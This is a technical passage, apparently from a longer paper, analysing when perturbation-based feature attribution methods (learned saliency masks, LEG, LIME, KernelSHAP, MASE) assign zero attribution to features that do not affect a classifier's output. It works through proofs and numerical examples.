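Fong and Vedaldi found that the search tends to exploit quirks of the network. One mask added sharp artefacts to the sky instead of deleting the pole in the picture. To discourage such masks, they added a penalty on differences between neighbouring mask entries, roughly $\lambda_2 \sum |m_j - m_k|^\beta$.

With this penalty, the exchange argument can fail. Suppose the three regions of the photograph are in a row, with the sky next to the sheep in region 2, and $\beta = 1$. Restoring the sky removes a penalty of $\lambda$ but creates an edge that adds a penalty of $\lambda_2$. If $\lambda_2 > \lambda$ and deletion still lowers the objective overall, the best mask deletes the whole photograph, and the sky gets the same attribution as the sheep.

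The published settings are $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, $\lambda_2 = 10^{-2}$ and $\beta = 3$. With $\beta = 3$, a gradual fade is cheaper than a sharp edge. Consider a straight edge between an object that the mask fully deletes and a null background. If $d_k$ is the step in the mask between cells $k-1$ and $k$, the best fade satisfies

$$d_k^2 - d_{k+1}^2 = \frac{\lambda}{3\lambda_2} = \frac{1}{300}.$$

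Solving this for steps that add up to 1 gives a mask that deletes 83% of the nearest background cell, more than half of each of the nearest three, and a little of the eighth. Each cell of the 28 × 28 mask covers 8 pixels, so the fade is about 64 pixels wide, more than a quarter of the image's width.

*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020) uses the same kinds of penalty but trains a second network to produce the masks. The exchange argument does not apply to such a network, because adjusting its weights to restore one feature also alters its other masks. Training the second network against a pool of classifiers, instead of a single fixed one, reduced the error in locating objects from 35.7% to 33.4%. But Phang and colleagues warn that the resulting masks may be inadequate for interpreting a specific classifier.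 A mask can highlight a region that other classifiers in the pool use but this one ignores.

### Fixed areas and learned budgets

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) object in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* that the score, the amount deleted and the smoothness have no common unit, so the meaning of the trade-off between them is unclear. They instead fix the area of the mask and search for the mask of that area with the highest score.

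If the mask's area is fixed and larger than necessary, the mask has to include surplus features. In the photograph, one region is enough for a score of 0.9. If the mask must keep two regions, all three pairs score 0.9, and two of them include the sky. The exchange argument fails because dropping the sky would change the area. When the area is too large, null features enter the mask before features that lower the class score.

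Fong and colleagues then choose the smallest area whose best mask reaches a target score. If the search covered every area and mask shape, this would restore the null property, because dropping a null feature would give a smaller mask with the same score. But they try only areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80%. If reaching the target score takes 21% of the image, the method selects a 40% mask, and the surplus 19% is about 9,500 pixels at 224 × 224. They also allow only smooth masks, so dropping a single null pixel may produce a mask that isn't allowed.

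SEAMS, a method that Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, introduced, learns the size of the mask during the search. Each pixel has a positive number $u_j$, and the mask value is

$$M_j = \min\big(1,\; \alpha\, u_j / \bar u\big),$$

where $\bar u$ is the average of the $u_j$ and $\alpha$ is the budget. The search minimises the squared change in the model's output plus $2\alpha$.

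Shrinking a null pixel's $u_j$ towards zero and reducing the budget $\alpha$ in proportion to $\bar u$ lowers the penalty and leaves all other mask values unchanged, as in the exchange proof. But $u_j$ never reaches exactly zero, so neither does the null pixel's mask value. Reducing $\alpha$ also changes all the removed pixels, because where the mask is close to 0, the pixel becomes a mixture of a distorted copy of the image, with weight $\alpha$, and a blurred copy, with weight $1-\alpha$. The extra weight on the blurred copy probably helps to preserve the output, but does not guarantee it.

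Repeating the search roughly shows how much of a mask is dispensable. On a small vision transformer, masks found with different random seeds had an average overlap (shared area divided by combined area) of 0.62. For masks of equal size, this means about a quarter of each mask is missing from the other. Those pixels may be null, or they may carry evidence that other pixels can replace.

Common tests can penalise a method for leaving out null pixels. In one test, Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest. The average class probability was 79.6% after 50 search steps and 73.1% after 500. They explain that a longer search makes the mask sparser, so it ranks fewer pixels. If a mask covers less than 10% of the image, the rest of the top 10% consists of pixels that the mask hardly distinguishes.

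### Partly deleted features

Soft masks can delete part of a feature, so the exchange proof requires that the score stay the same at every mask value between 0 and 1. In the earlier example $f(t) = t(1-t)$, with input 1 and replacement value 0, the feature is null for on/off masks. But the preservation game maximises $m(1-m) - \lambda m$, which for $\lambda < 1$ is highest at $m = (1-\lambda)/2$, so with a small $\lambda$ the feature gets an attribution of nearly one half. The total Sobol index has the same problem when mask values are continuous, as in Fel and colleagues' image experiments, and gives the feature in this example an attribution of 1.

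In practice, most learned masks end up close to 0 or 1. Phang and colleagues found this for most of the masks they trained, and Trędowicz and colleagues report only a narrow band of intermediate values. Rounding such a mask changes it little, though it is still worth running the model again to check that the score holds.

The exchange argument also gives a way to correct for surplus features after rounding. The procedure restores the deleted regions one at a time and keeps each one restored if the score does not change. Restoring a null region never changes the score, so no null region remains deleted at the end. With 64 regions, this takes at most 64 more model runs.

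## Methods that fit a linear model to perturbed inputs

Some methods fit a linear formula to all the perturbed outputs and use its coefficients as attributions. Each coefficient estimates the effect of one feature with the others held fixed, so the fit can separate regions that the masks usually hide together. In the photograph of two sheep and sky, centred RISE gave the sky 0.32 when the sky's mask entry was copied from a sheep's nine times in ten. A linear fit with an intercept gives the sky exactly zero on the same masks. But that zero depends on how the mask entries vary together, whether the formula has an intercept, and how much weight each mask gets.

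### The least-squares solution

Write $Z$ for the perturbation, a vector with one entry per feature, and $D$ for the resulting change in the model's output. The fit chooses the attributions $\phi$ that minimise $E[(D - Z^\top\phi)^2]$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $E[ZZ^\top]\,\phi = E[ZD]$, so if the matrix has an inverse,

$$\phi = E[ZZ^\top]^{-1}\,E[ZD].$$

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, call the minimised quantity infidelity and use it to score any explanation. Their $Z$ is the part removed from the input, so $D = f(x) - f(x-Z)$. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) keeps this convention. Yeh and colleagues write the best explanation as

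$$\phi = E[ZZ^\top]^{-1}\,E\big[ZZ^\top\,\mathrm{IG}(Z)\big],$$

where $\mathrm{IG}(Z)$ is the average gradient on the straight line from $x-Z$ to $x$. They describe this as a smoothed version of integrated gradients. But $Z^\top\mathrm{IG}(Z)$ is just $D$, so the formula reduces to the one above and needs only the model's outputs.

The linearly estimated gradient (LEG), which Luo, Barut and Jin, in *Statistically Consistent Saliency Estimation*, introduced for image classifiers, adds random noise $Z$ to the image instead of removing parts of it. Here $D = f(x+Z) - f(x)$. For noise with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, their closed form is

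$$\phi = \Sigma^{-1}E[ZD].$$

This is the least-squares solution, since $E[ZZ^\top] = \Sigma$ when the mean is zero. Luo and colleagues' definition of LEG has the opposite sign, because it matches $D$ to $\phi^\top(x - x')$, which equals $-\phi^\top Z$ for the noisy image $x' = x + Z$. For $f(x) = 3x$, the definition gives $-3$ and the closed form gives 3. The closed form must be the intended one, because they state that LEG approaches the gradient as the noise shrinks. *MASE* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) repeats both formulas, including the mismatch, in a version for text that perturbs word embeddings.

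LIME and KernelSHAP, which is Lundberg and Lee's method for estimating Shapley values by regression, fit masked scores. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, write both as the fit

$$g(m) \approx \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i\, m_i.$$

The intercept $\phi_0$ is a free constant in LIME, but in KernelSHAP it is the score with everything hidden. The two methods also weight the masks differently.

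### Total invariance

If no perturbation changes the output, $D = 0$, so $E[ZD] = 0$ and every attribution is zero. This holds for any perturbation distribution, even one with the wrong mean or strong dependence. The attributions are also exactly zero in a finite sample, which is not true of null features in general.

A linear model fitted to the scores themselves needs an intercept to give zero to features that change nothing. The formula for LIME in *GLIME* (2023) has no intercept. Suppose a classifier returns $c$ for every mask, and each mask keeps or removes each feature by an independent fair coin toss. With equal weights on all masks and no penalty on large coefficients, the formula gives each of the $n$ features $2c/(n+1)$. With three features and $c = 0.9$, each gets 0.45. An intercept would absorb the constant and leave every feature at zero, and LIME's software does fit one.

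Luo and colleagues warn that very weak noise leaves the predictions unchanged, "resulting in a LEG near zero". This is true if the classifier is flat around the image or rounds its outputs. Otherwise weak noise does not bring LEG close to zero, because multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ compensates for the small changes. For $f(x) = 3x$, LEG is 3 at every noise level.

### The condition for a null feature

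Suppose now that the output changes, but never because of feature $i$. Let $W$ be the entries of $Z$ other than $Z_i$. Feature $i$ is null if $D = h(W)$ for some function $h$.

**Lemma.** Least squares without an intercept assigns zero to a null feature $i$ for every model exactly when $E[Z_i \mid W]$ is a linear function of $W$ wherever $W \neq 0$. With an intercept, the condition is that $E[Z_i \mid W]$ is a linear function of $W$ plus a constant.

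To prove it, let $a^\top W$ be the best linear prediction of $Z_i$ from the other entries, and let $R = Z_i - a^\top W$ be its error. Least squares makes $R$ uncorrelated with $W$, in the sense that $E[RW] = 0$. It also makes the residual of the main fit, $e = D - Z^\top\phi$, satisfy $E[Ze] = 0$. Multiplying $D = Z^\top\phi + e$ by $R$ and averaging removes every term except the one for feature $i$:

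$$E[RD] = \phi_i\,E[R Z_i] = \phi_i\,E[R^2], \qquad\text{so}\qquad \phi_i = \frac{E[RD]}{E[R^2]}.$$

For a null feature, $D = h(W)$, and averaging over $Z_i$ first gives

$$E[RD] = E\Big[\big(E[Z_i \mid W] - a^\top W\big)\,h(W)\Big].$$

If the conditional mean is linear, it equals its own best linear prediction, so the gap in the inner brackets is zero and $\phi_i = 0$. If the gap is not zero, we can choose a model for which $h$ equals the gap. The expectation is then the average of a square, which is positive, so this model's null feature receives a non-zero attribution.

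The point $W = 0$ is exempt because nothing except the null feature is perturbed there, so $h(0) = 0$ for every model. Occlusion needs this exemption because it hides one feature at a time. As a function of $W$, $Z_i$ is therefore 1 at $W = 0$ and 0 elsewhere, so it is linear except at $W = 0$. Yeh and colleagues show that the infidelity optimum for these perturbations is occlusion, which has the null property.

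If the fitted model has an intercept, $R$ has mean zero, so adding a constant to $h$ changes nothing. The same proof then works with "affine" in place of "linear", and the exemption disappears.

Several kinds of perturbation meet the condition:

- For independent noise with mean zero, $E[Z_i \mid W] = 0$.
- For independent masks, $E[m_i \mid \text{others}]$ is the keep probability, a constant, so the fit needs an intercept.
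- For a sky that copies region 2 nine times in ten, the conditional mean of its mask entry is $0.1 + 0.8\,m_2$. This is affine, so with an intercept the attributions are $(0.4, 0.4, 0)$.

The lemma is unnecessary for a model without interactions. If $g(m) = a_0 + \sum_i a_i m_i$, a linear fit with an intercept matches the scores exactly and its coefficients are the $a_i$, whichever masks are used. The lemma matters because classifier scores are rarely additive.

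### Gaussian noise and Stein's lemma

Centred Gaussian noise meets the condition for any covariance matrix, because the conditional mean of one Gaussian entry given the others is always linear. Stein's lemma confirms this another way, and also identifies what LEG measures. The density $p$ of the noise satisfies $\nabla p(z) = -\Sigma^{-1}z\,p(z)$. Integrating by parts, for a function $h$ that is differentiable almost everywhere and does not jump or grow too fast,

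$$\Sigma^{-1}E[Z\,h(Z)] = -\int h(z)\,\nabla p(z)\,dz = \int p(z)\,\nabla h(z)\,dz = E[\nabla h(Z)].$$

Taking $h(Z) = f(x+Z) - f(x)$ shows that LEG is the average gradient of the network over the noisy images. If feature $i$ never affects the output, its partial derivative is zero everywhere, so its average is also zero.

SmoothGrad averages a model's gradients over noisy copies of an image. By Stein's lemma, LEG gives exactly the same average without access to the gradients, provided both methods use the same Gaussian noise. This holds even if the network is non-linear and the noise is not independent. Luo and colleagues make a weaker claim, that LEG with independent Gaussian noise "behaves similar to" SmoothGrad and that the two agree exactly if the model is linear near the image.

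This is useful because Luo and colleagues recommend strongly correlated noise, which makes their estimate converge faster. In RISE, correlation between neighbouring pixels gives null pixels nonzero attribution. In LEG, multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ removes this effect exactly, as long as the noise is Gaussian and the calculation uses the full covariance matrix.

Luo and colleagues' preferred estimator, LEG-TV, only partly keeps this guarantee. Among the maps that fit the data closely enough, it selects the one with the smallest total difference between neighbouring pixels. Like the smoothness penalties on learned masks, this can give a null pixel the value of an important neighbour. It also leaves the map's average undetermined. Under total invariance with their recommended noise, any constant map satisfies the constraint and has no differences between neighbours, so 0 and 0.5 at every pixel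 are equally good solutions. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the method identifies LEG only up to a constant, though they found almost no shift in their experiments. They suggest estimating the average separately, which would restore the zero in this case.

### Wrong mean, missing intercept and dependence

The next table shows four fits for the photograph. The perturbation is $Z = 1 - m$, which is 1 for each hidden region, and the change in output is $D = 0.8\,Z_1Z_2$, since the score falls only when both sheep are hidden. In the first three rows, each region is hidden independently with probability 1/2.

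| Fit | Region 1 (sheep) | Region 2 (sheep) | Region 3 (sky) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEG's closed form, masks not centred | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Least squares without an intercept | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Least squares with an intercept | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| With an intercept, but the masks keep the sky only when they keep both sheep | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

**Wrong mean.** LEG's closed form assumes that $E[Z] = 0$. When the mean is different, the formula gives

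$$\Sigma^{-1}E[ZD] = \Sigma^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(Z,D) + E[D]\,\Sigma^{-1}E[Z].$$

The first term is the correct fit with an intercept, $(0.4, 0.4, 0)$. The second term adds $0.2 \times (1/2)/(1/4) = 0.4$ to every region, because $E[D] = 0.2$ and each entry of $Z$ has mean 1/2 and variance 1/4. Subtracting the mean from $Z$ before applying the formula removes the error.

The same mistake can happen with Gaussian noise. The background of a handwritten digit is pure black, so half of the noise values would make a background pixel darker than black. Suppose the code clips those values to zero and then computes $Z$ from the clipped image. With independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the clipped noise on a black pixel has mean $0.40\sigma$ and variance $0.34\sigma^2$, so a null background pixel gets about $1.2\,E[D]/\sigma$ instead of zero. Clipping is harmless if the formula uses the original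 Gaussian values, because clipping is then part of the model, and the output still doesn't depend on the null pixel's noise.

A linear model without an intercept must predict zero when nothing is hidden, whereas the best fit with an intercept, $-0.2 + 0.4Z_1 + 0.4Z_2$, predicts $-0.2$. A negative coefficient on the sky partly replaces the missing intercept by lowering predictions that are too high. The result also depends on how the masks are encoded. Regressing the scores $g(m)$ on $m$ instead of $D$ on $1-m$, again without an intercept, gives $(0.55, 0.55, 0.15)$, so the sky's false attribution changes sign even though the masks and outputs are the same. With an intercept, both versions give $(0.4, 0.4, 0)$.

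The infidelity optimum has no intercept, and this affects one of the new explanations that Yeh and colleagues derive from it. Their "noisy baseline" sets $Z = x - b - \varepsilon$, where $b$ is the replacement value and $\varepsilon$ is centred noise. If the noise is independent and Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, Stein's lemma gives

$$\phi = \bar\nabla + \frac{E[D] - \mu^\top\bar\nabla}{\sigma^2 + \|\mu\|^2}\,\mu, \qquad \mu = x - b,$$

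where $\bar\nabla$ is the average gradient over the perturbed inputs. A null pixel has no gradient, so its attribution is a constant times its own difference from the baseline. Across the null part of the image, the map is therefore a copy of the image itself.

For example, if $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1^2$, the input is $(1,1)$, the baseline is $(0,0)$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, both pixels get an attribution of 1/3, although the model ignores the second one. Fitting the linear model with an intercept gives the second pixel zero, but in this example it also gives the first pixel zero, because $x_1^2$ rises equally on both sides of the baseline.

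**Dependence.** In the last row of the table, coin tosses decide whether to keep each sheep, and the sky stays only if both sheep do, so $m_3 = m_1m_2$. The score expands to

$$g(m) = 0.1 + 0.8\,m_1 + 0.8\,m_2 - 0.8\,m_1m_2,$$

so the formula fits every score perfectly by giving the sky $-0.8$. The conditional mean of $m_3$ is the product $m_1m_2$, which is not affine. A perfect fit therefore does not show that the attributions are right.

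Adding the missing combinations does not solve this. If the sky's entry follows the rule nine times in ten and does the opposite otherwise, all eight masks occur, but the sky still gets $-0.31$. If the sky's entry instead copies a single sheep's entry nine times in ten, there is no error, as shown above. So the form of the dependence matters more than its strength.

Karakaya and Ercetin treat the linear formula's error as Gaussian noise on the model's outputs, which they regard as a worst case for the capacity of a query. This is convenient for estimating how many masks a method needs. But the error is a fixed function of the mask, so extra masks do not average it out. The lemma describes exactly when it affects a null feature's coefficient.

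### When the matrix has no inverse

The solution is unique only if $E[ZZ^\top]$ has an inverse. It has no inverse if two regions are always kept or removed together, or if the sample has fewer masks than features. Yeh and colleagues suggest using the pseudo-inverse, which gives the solution whose coefficients have the lowest sum of squares, or adding a small amount to the diagonal of the matrix. They report that this works well in experiments, but it does not preserve the null property.

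Their "square removal" method hides one square patch of fixed size at a random position. A $10 \times 10$ patch has 46,225 positions in a $224 \times 224$ image, which has 50,176 pixels, so there are too few distinct perturbations to determine the attributions. A row of four pixels shows what can go wrong. Suppose the method hides two neighbouring pixels at a time, and the output falls by 1 whenever it hides pixel 1. The attributions must then satisfy

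$$\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 1, \qquad \phi_2 + \phi_3 = 0, \qquad \phi_3 + \phi_4 = 0.$$

The correct answer $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ satisfies all three equations, but the solution with the smallest sum of squares is $(0.75, 0.25, -0.25, 0.25)$. The three null pixels receive nonzero attributions because spreading the effect across pixels reduces the sum of squares. Under total invariance, the smallest solution is still zero everywhere.

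Adding to the diagonal can also create false attributions when the matrix is invertible. LIME's software adds a penalty equal to the sum of squared coefficients. With 1,000 unweighted masks and a sky that copies region 2 nine times in ten, this penalty gives the sky about 0.003 instead of zero. With independent masks, the sky's expected covariance with the score is already zero, so the penalty creates no false attribution to the sky on average.

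### LIME with a finite bandwidth

LIME gives more weight to masks that leave the input closer to the original. The bandwidth $\nu$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. A weighted fit is the same as an unweighted fit to masks drawn from a different distribution, in which each mask's probability is multiplied by its weight. The lemma therefore applies to LIME if one calculates the conditional mean under this distribution.

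For tables, this gives exact zeros. LIME's software cuts each column into four bins with equal numbers of training rows. To make a perturbed row, it picks a bin at random for each column and draws a value from it. The mask entry $m_j$ is 1 if the bin is the one that contains the original value. The weight is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\nu^2}\sum_j (1-m_j)\Big) = \prod_j \exp\Big(-\frac{1-m_j}{2\nu^2}\Big).$$

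The weight is a product of one factor per column, so the columns stay independent after reweighting. The conditional mean of $m_i$ is then constant, so an unused column gets zero at any bandwidth if the fit includes an intercept. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, prove this for any bounded model, in the limit of many samples and without the penalty on large coefficients. They also trained a model that ignored the last six columns of a wine-quality dataset, and LIME's coefficients for those columns were zero apart from sampling noise. The earlier *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) found the same in a simpler setting, with a linear model that used two of ten features.

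The bandwidth can still change the coefficients of the columns that the model uses, and even reverse their signs. The choice of bins can reduce these coefficients to zero. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a linear model of ten columns with evenly spread values, at an input near the middle of the data. The coefficients were clearly non-zero with four bins per column but all nearly zero with five, because values in the middle bin have the same average as values in the other bins.

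For images, LIME uses a different weight. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe software that hides each superpixel by an independent fair coin toss. If a mask hides $s$ of the $n$ superpixels, its weight is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{1-s/n}\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\Big),$$

with a default bandwidth of 0.25. This weight does not split into one factor per superpixel, so reweighting makes the mask entries depend on each other. The conditional mean of one entry is then a curved function of how many others the mask keeps, and the exact zero is lost.

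Garreau and Mardaoui calculate the coefficients for a model that returns 1 if all the pixels of a given shape are bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets exactly 1 and all the others get exactly 0, because the score is then additive. If the shape spans $p$ superpixels, each of those gets about $1/2^{p-1}$ and the rest get about 0, but only when the bandwidth is large. At a finite bandwidth, their formula gives the rest a small non-zero coefficient. For example, if there are three superpixels and the shape spans two, the third gets 0.008 at the default setting.

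The sheep photograph contains the same kind of interaction, multiplied by $-0.8$. Default image LIME attributes about $0.18$ to each sheep and $-0.006$ to the sky. Each sheep gets less than 0.4 because the masks that hide both sheep have only 6% of the total weight. The sky's error is about 3% of the size of a sheep's attribution.

This error hardly matters in practice. With 64 superpixels, two of them sheep and the rest null, each null superpixel's expected coefficient is below 0.00001 in absolute value, far smaller than the sampling error with LIME's default of 1,000 masks. Still, independent masks do not guarantee an exact zero if weighting the masks removes that independence.

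Ribeiro and colleagues' original scheme chooses how many features to keep before choosing which ones, so the mask entries are dependent even before weighting. But if every number from 0 to $n$ is equally likely, a mask that keeps $k$ of the other $n-1$ features also keeps feature $i$ with probability $(k+1)/(n+1)$. This probability is affine in the other mask entries, so an unweighted fit with an intercept has the null property. Distance weights can again make the relationship nonlinear. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) proves that when the model only checks whether one word is present, the other words get a coefficient of zero. For models that combine several words, it claims only that the coefficients of the remaining words are small.

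### KernelSHAP and the weights that work

KernelSHAP weights a mask that keeps $s$ of $n$ features by

$$w(s) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}.$$

This weight is infinite for $s = 0$ and $s = n$. Yeh and colleagues print the same expression as a probability distribution for the perturbations, but it cannot be sampled as written. The infinite weights instead act as constraints that force the fit to exactly match the score both when everything is hidden and when nothing is hidden, which guarantees completeness.

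Lundberg and Lee's weights are the only ones that also guarantee the null property, among weights that depend only on how many features a mask keeps. To see this, write $v(S) = g(S) - g(\emptyset)$ and solve the constrained fit for arbitrary positive weights $w(s)$:

$$\phi_i = \frac{v(N)}{n} + \frac{A_i - \bar A}{\alpha}, \qquad A_i = \sum_{\substack{S \ni i\\ S \neq N}} w(|S|)\,v(S), \qquad \alpha = \sum_{s=1}^{n-1}\binom{n-2}{s-1}w(s).$$

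Here $N$ is the group of all features and $\bar A$ is the average of the $A_i$. For any weights, this rule is linear in the scores, treats interchangeable features equally and satisfies completeness, which are three of Shapley's four axioms. If the rule also has the null property, it must be the Shapley value by Shapley's theorem.

It remains to find the weights that produce it. A linear rule has the null property only if the coefficients of $v(S\cup\{i\})$ and $v(S)$ in $\phi_i$ are equal and opposite. For a group $S$ of $s$ features without $i$, where $1 \le s \le n-2$, these coefficients are

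$$\frac{(n-s-1)\,w(s+1)}{n\alpha} \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\frac{s\,w(s)}{n\alpha}.$$

The null property therefore requires

$$\frac{w(s+1)}{w(s)} = \frac{s}{n-s-1}.$$

This determines the weights up to a common factor, and Lundberg and Lee's formula satisfies it. Their weights also fit the lemma, because if a mask keeps $k$ of the other $n-1$ features, the conditional mean of $m_i$ under these weights is $k/(n-1)$, which is linear in the other entries.

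In the photograph, the only weights left to choose are $w(1)$ for masks that keep one region and $w(2)$ for masks that keep two. The formula gives the sky

$$\phi_3 = \frac{0.8}{3}\cdot\frac{w(2)-w(1)}{w(2)+w(1)}.$$

Equal weights, which are the Shapley weights for three features, give $(0.4, 0.4, 0)$. If pairs count three times as much as single regions, the attributions become $(1/3, 1/3, 2/15)$. They still sum to 0.8, and the two sheep still get equal amounts, so checking the total or the symmetry would not reveal that the third value should be zero. A practitioner might reasonably choose such weights, for example to keep the masked images close to the original.

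A method can also have the null property when its weights depend on which features a mask keeps, not just how many. With three features and both endpoints fixed, it is enough for each mask to have the same weight as its complement, which keeps exactly the features the mask hides. Such a method may give interchangeable features different scores, so its scores need not be Shapley values.

Making the fit match the score exactly when all regions are visible and when all are hidden matters as much as using the Shapley weights. If a fit uses those weights but leaves out these two masks and has a free intercept, the sky still gets zero with three regions. But with four regions, three sheep and the sky, and a score that falls by 0.8 only when all three sheep are hidden, the fit gives each sheep 0.17 and the sky $-0.10$. Requiring the fit to match the score at those two masks gives each sheep 0.27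 and the sky 0.

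## When invariance is tested with one perturbation and attribution computed with another

The lemma for linear fits uses the same perturbations to test whether a feature changes the output and to compute the fit. People usually test a feature by deleting it. If the fit uses small random noise instead, the lemma no longer connects the result of the deletion test to the feature's attribution.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) includes a proof that constructs, from a model $f$, a second model that equals $f$ in a small ball around the input and an arbitrary function further away, with a smooth join in between. Both models therefore have the same gradient at the input. A similar construction works for attributions computed from noisy inputs. A finite sample of noisy inputs almost surely misses the input with one word deleted, so one can change the model's output at that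 point without changing any sampled output. A formula that uses only the noisy outputs therefore cannot guarantee that deleting a word has no effect when its attribution is zero. A deletion test that finds no effect also does not guarantee that the attribution from noise will be zero.

### How MASE perturbs a text

MASE, the version of LEG for text, is a good example because Yang and colleagues claim a property about absent words for a method that never removes a word. A language model first turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word. For a text with embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_n$, MASE draws one random factor per word and runs the model on the scaled embeddings:

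$$F(c) = f(c_1e_1,\dots,c_ne_n), \qquad c \sim \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{1},\Sigma).$$

Factors of 1 leave the text unchanged. A factor of 0 replaces a word's embedding with zeros, which is what deletion means in the calculations below. MASE then applies LEG's formula to the noise $Z = c - \mathbf{1}$ and the change in output $F(c)-F(\mathbf{1})$. By Stein's lemma, the attribution $\phi_i$ is the average slope of the output as word $i$'s factor changes.

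Yang and colleagues state this formula for noise on every number in the embeddings and require the noise to have an invertible covariance matrix. Their own scheme cannot meet this requirement because it draws only 80 random factors for an 80-word text, whose BERT embeddings contain 61,440 numbers (768 per word). The formula does work for the 80 factors themselves, which is presumably what they intended.

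### The missingness property

Yang and colleagues state that an absent word receives zero attribution. They promise proofs of MASE's properties but give none for this one.

If an absent word has an embedding of zero, scaling the embedding leaves it at zero, so $F$ does not depend on $c_i$. The slope of $F$ in $c_i$ is then zero everywhere, and so is the average slope. This holds for any covariance matrix $\Sigma$.

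The assumption about the embedding is not always true. Software often pads short texts to a fixed length with a filler token, and a model can learn a non-zero embedding for that token. BERT's embedding layer also adds information about each word's position, so its output for a filler token is generally not zero. The attribution can still be zero if the model's later layers ignore the filler. Yang and colleagues describe the effects of such tokens as unclear.

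The proof also concerns the expected value, and an estimate from a finite sample can differ from it. Suppose a linear model reads 80 words, of which 79 have equal effects and the last has a zero embedding. With 1,000 runs and independent noise, the formula typically gives the last word a value 28% as large as another word's true effect. An ordinary least-squares fit to the same runs would give it exactly zero, because the fit uses the sampled noise's actual correlations instead of the theoretical $\Sigma$.

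A variant called MASE_Sparse also removes most of these errors. It looks for the attributions with the smallest sum of absolute values that fit the data to within a tolerance $L$. If $\Sigma = \sigma^2 I$, the solution is

$$\phi_i = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(a_i)\,\max(|a_i|-L,\,0)}{\sigma^2},$$

where $a_i$ is the sample average of $Z_i\,(F(c)-F(\mathbf{1}))$. Small chance values become exactly zero, but so do small real effects. Yang and colleagues warn that this variant determines the attributions only up to a constant shift, as is true of LEG-TV. The warning doesn't apply here, because MASE_Sparse penalises the values themselves and not the differences between neighbours. If no perturbation changes the output, its only solution is zero for every word.

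### Additive and multiplicative noise

LEG adds noise to the input instead of scaling it. The proof of missingness then fails, because a zero vector plus noise is no longer zero. For a linear model with a one-word input, $f(e) = w\cdot e$, additive noise gives the attribution vector $w$, with one entry per embedding coordinate, while scaling gives the single value $w\cdot e$. If $e = 0$, deleting the word changes nothing and scaling correctly gives 0, but additive noise still gives $w$.

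Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe eight attribution methods as linear fits that differ in their noise and in how they measure error. They note the same difference between $w$ and the product of weight and input, and they recommend additive noise for continuous data because it recovers the model's weights. That is sensible if the goal is to know the weights, but for the null property with a replacement value of zero, the product is correct because it equals the change in output when the feature is replaced.

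Noise can also bring back part of a feature that a mask has removed. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) shows that adding noise to a mask can turn a 0 into a small non-zero number. Multiplying the mask by noise leaves the 0 unchanged.

This matters when implementing MASE, because the factor $1 + Z_i$ is a mask entry with noise added. For a deleted word with $w\cdot e = 2$, the attribution is 0 if the code overwrites the embedding with zeros before scaling, but 2 if it keeps the embedding and uses the factor $0 + Z_i$.

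Xue and colleagues average a classifier's outputs over random on/off masks to make its predictions more stable, and *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) uses the same averaging. A null feature stays null under this averaging because none of the averaged scores depends on that feature's mask entry. It may not stay null when noise is added to the mask instead. For $h(c) = c^2(1-c)$, the score is 0 at both $c = 0$ and $c = 1$, but averaging over Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ changes these scores to $\sigma^2$ and $-2\sigma^2$.

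### Errors in both directions

Scaling agrees with deletion when the embedding is zero, but most words have non-zero embeddings. Let $h(c)$ be the model's output when one word's scaling factor is $c$ and all the others are 1.

Suppose $h(c) = c(1-c)$, the function that caused problems earlier for partly deleted features. Deleting the word changes nothing, since $h(0) = h(1) = 0$. But the slope is $1-2c$, which averages $-1$ over factors centred on 1 at every noise level, and taking more samples would not correct this. A reader would therefore take the word for evidence against the class.

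Han and colleagues give a similar example with a sine wave. If $c$ is the factor that scales the feature, $h(c) = \sin(\pi c)$ is 0 both when the feature is deleted ($c = 0$) and when it is unchanged ($c = 1$), yet scaling noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives an attribution of about $-2.99$. They present this as a weakness of on/off masks, which cannot detect the wave. The criticism is fair if the aim is to recover the whole function, but the masks correctly show that deletion has no effect.

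The opposite error occurs when the output is 1 for $c > 0.5$ and 0 otherwise. Deletion lowers the output by 1. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the threshold is five standard deviations away, and the attribution is about 0.000015. In a sample of 1,000 runs, the chance that any factor crosses the threshold is about 0.03%, so the estimate would almost always be exactly zero.

A less artificial case is a model that uses only an embedding's direction, not its length. MASE keeps the direction fixed to preserve the word's meaning, so its noise cannot affect such a model unless a scaling factor becomes negative. Many language models normalise the length of each word's vector at the start of every layer, but they also carry the unnormalised vector forward. Scaling therefore usually has some effect, though it may be much smaller than the effect of deletion.

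The table gives the attribution for each function at several noise levels. In the last column, the output is 1 for a vector in the word's own direction, $-1$ for one in the opposite direction and 0 for a zero vector.

| Standard deviation of the factor | Share of negative factors | $c(1-c)$ | Step at 0.5 | Direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 0 | −1 | 0.000015 | about 0 |
| 0.2 | about 0 | −1 | 0.09 | 0.000015 |
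| 0.32 | 0.08% | −1 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | −1 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
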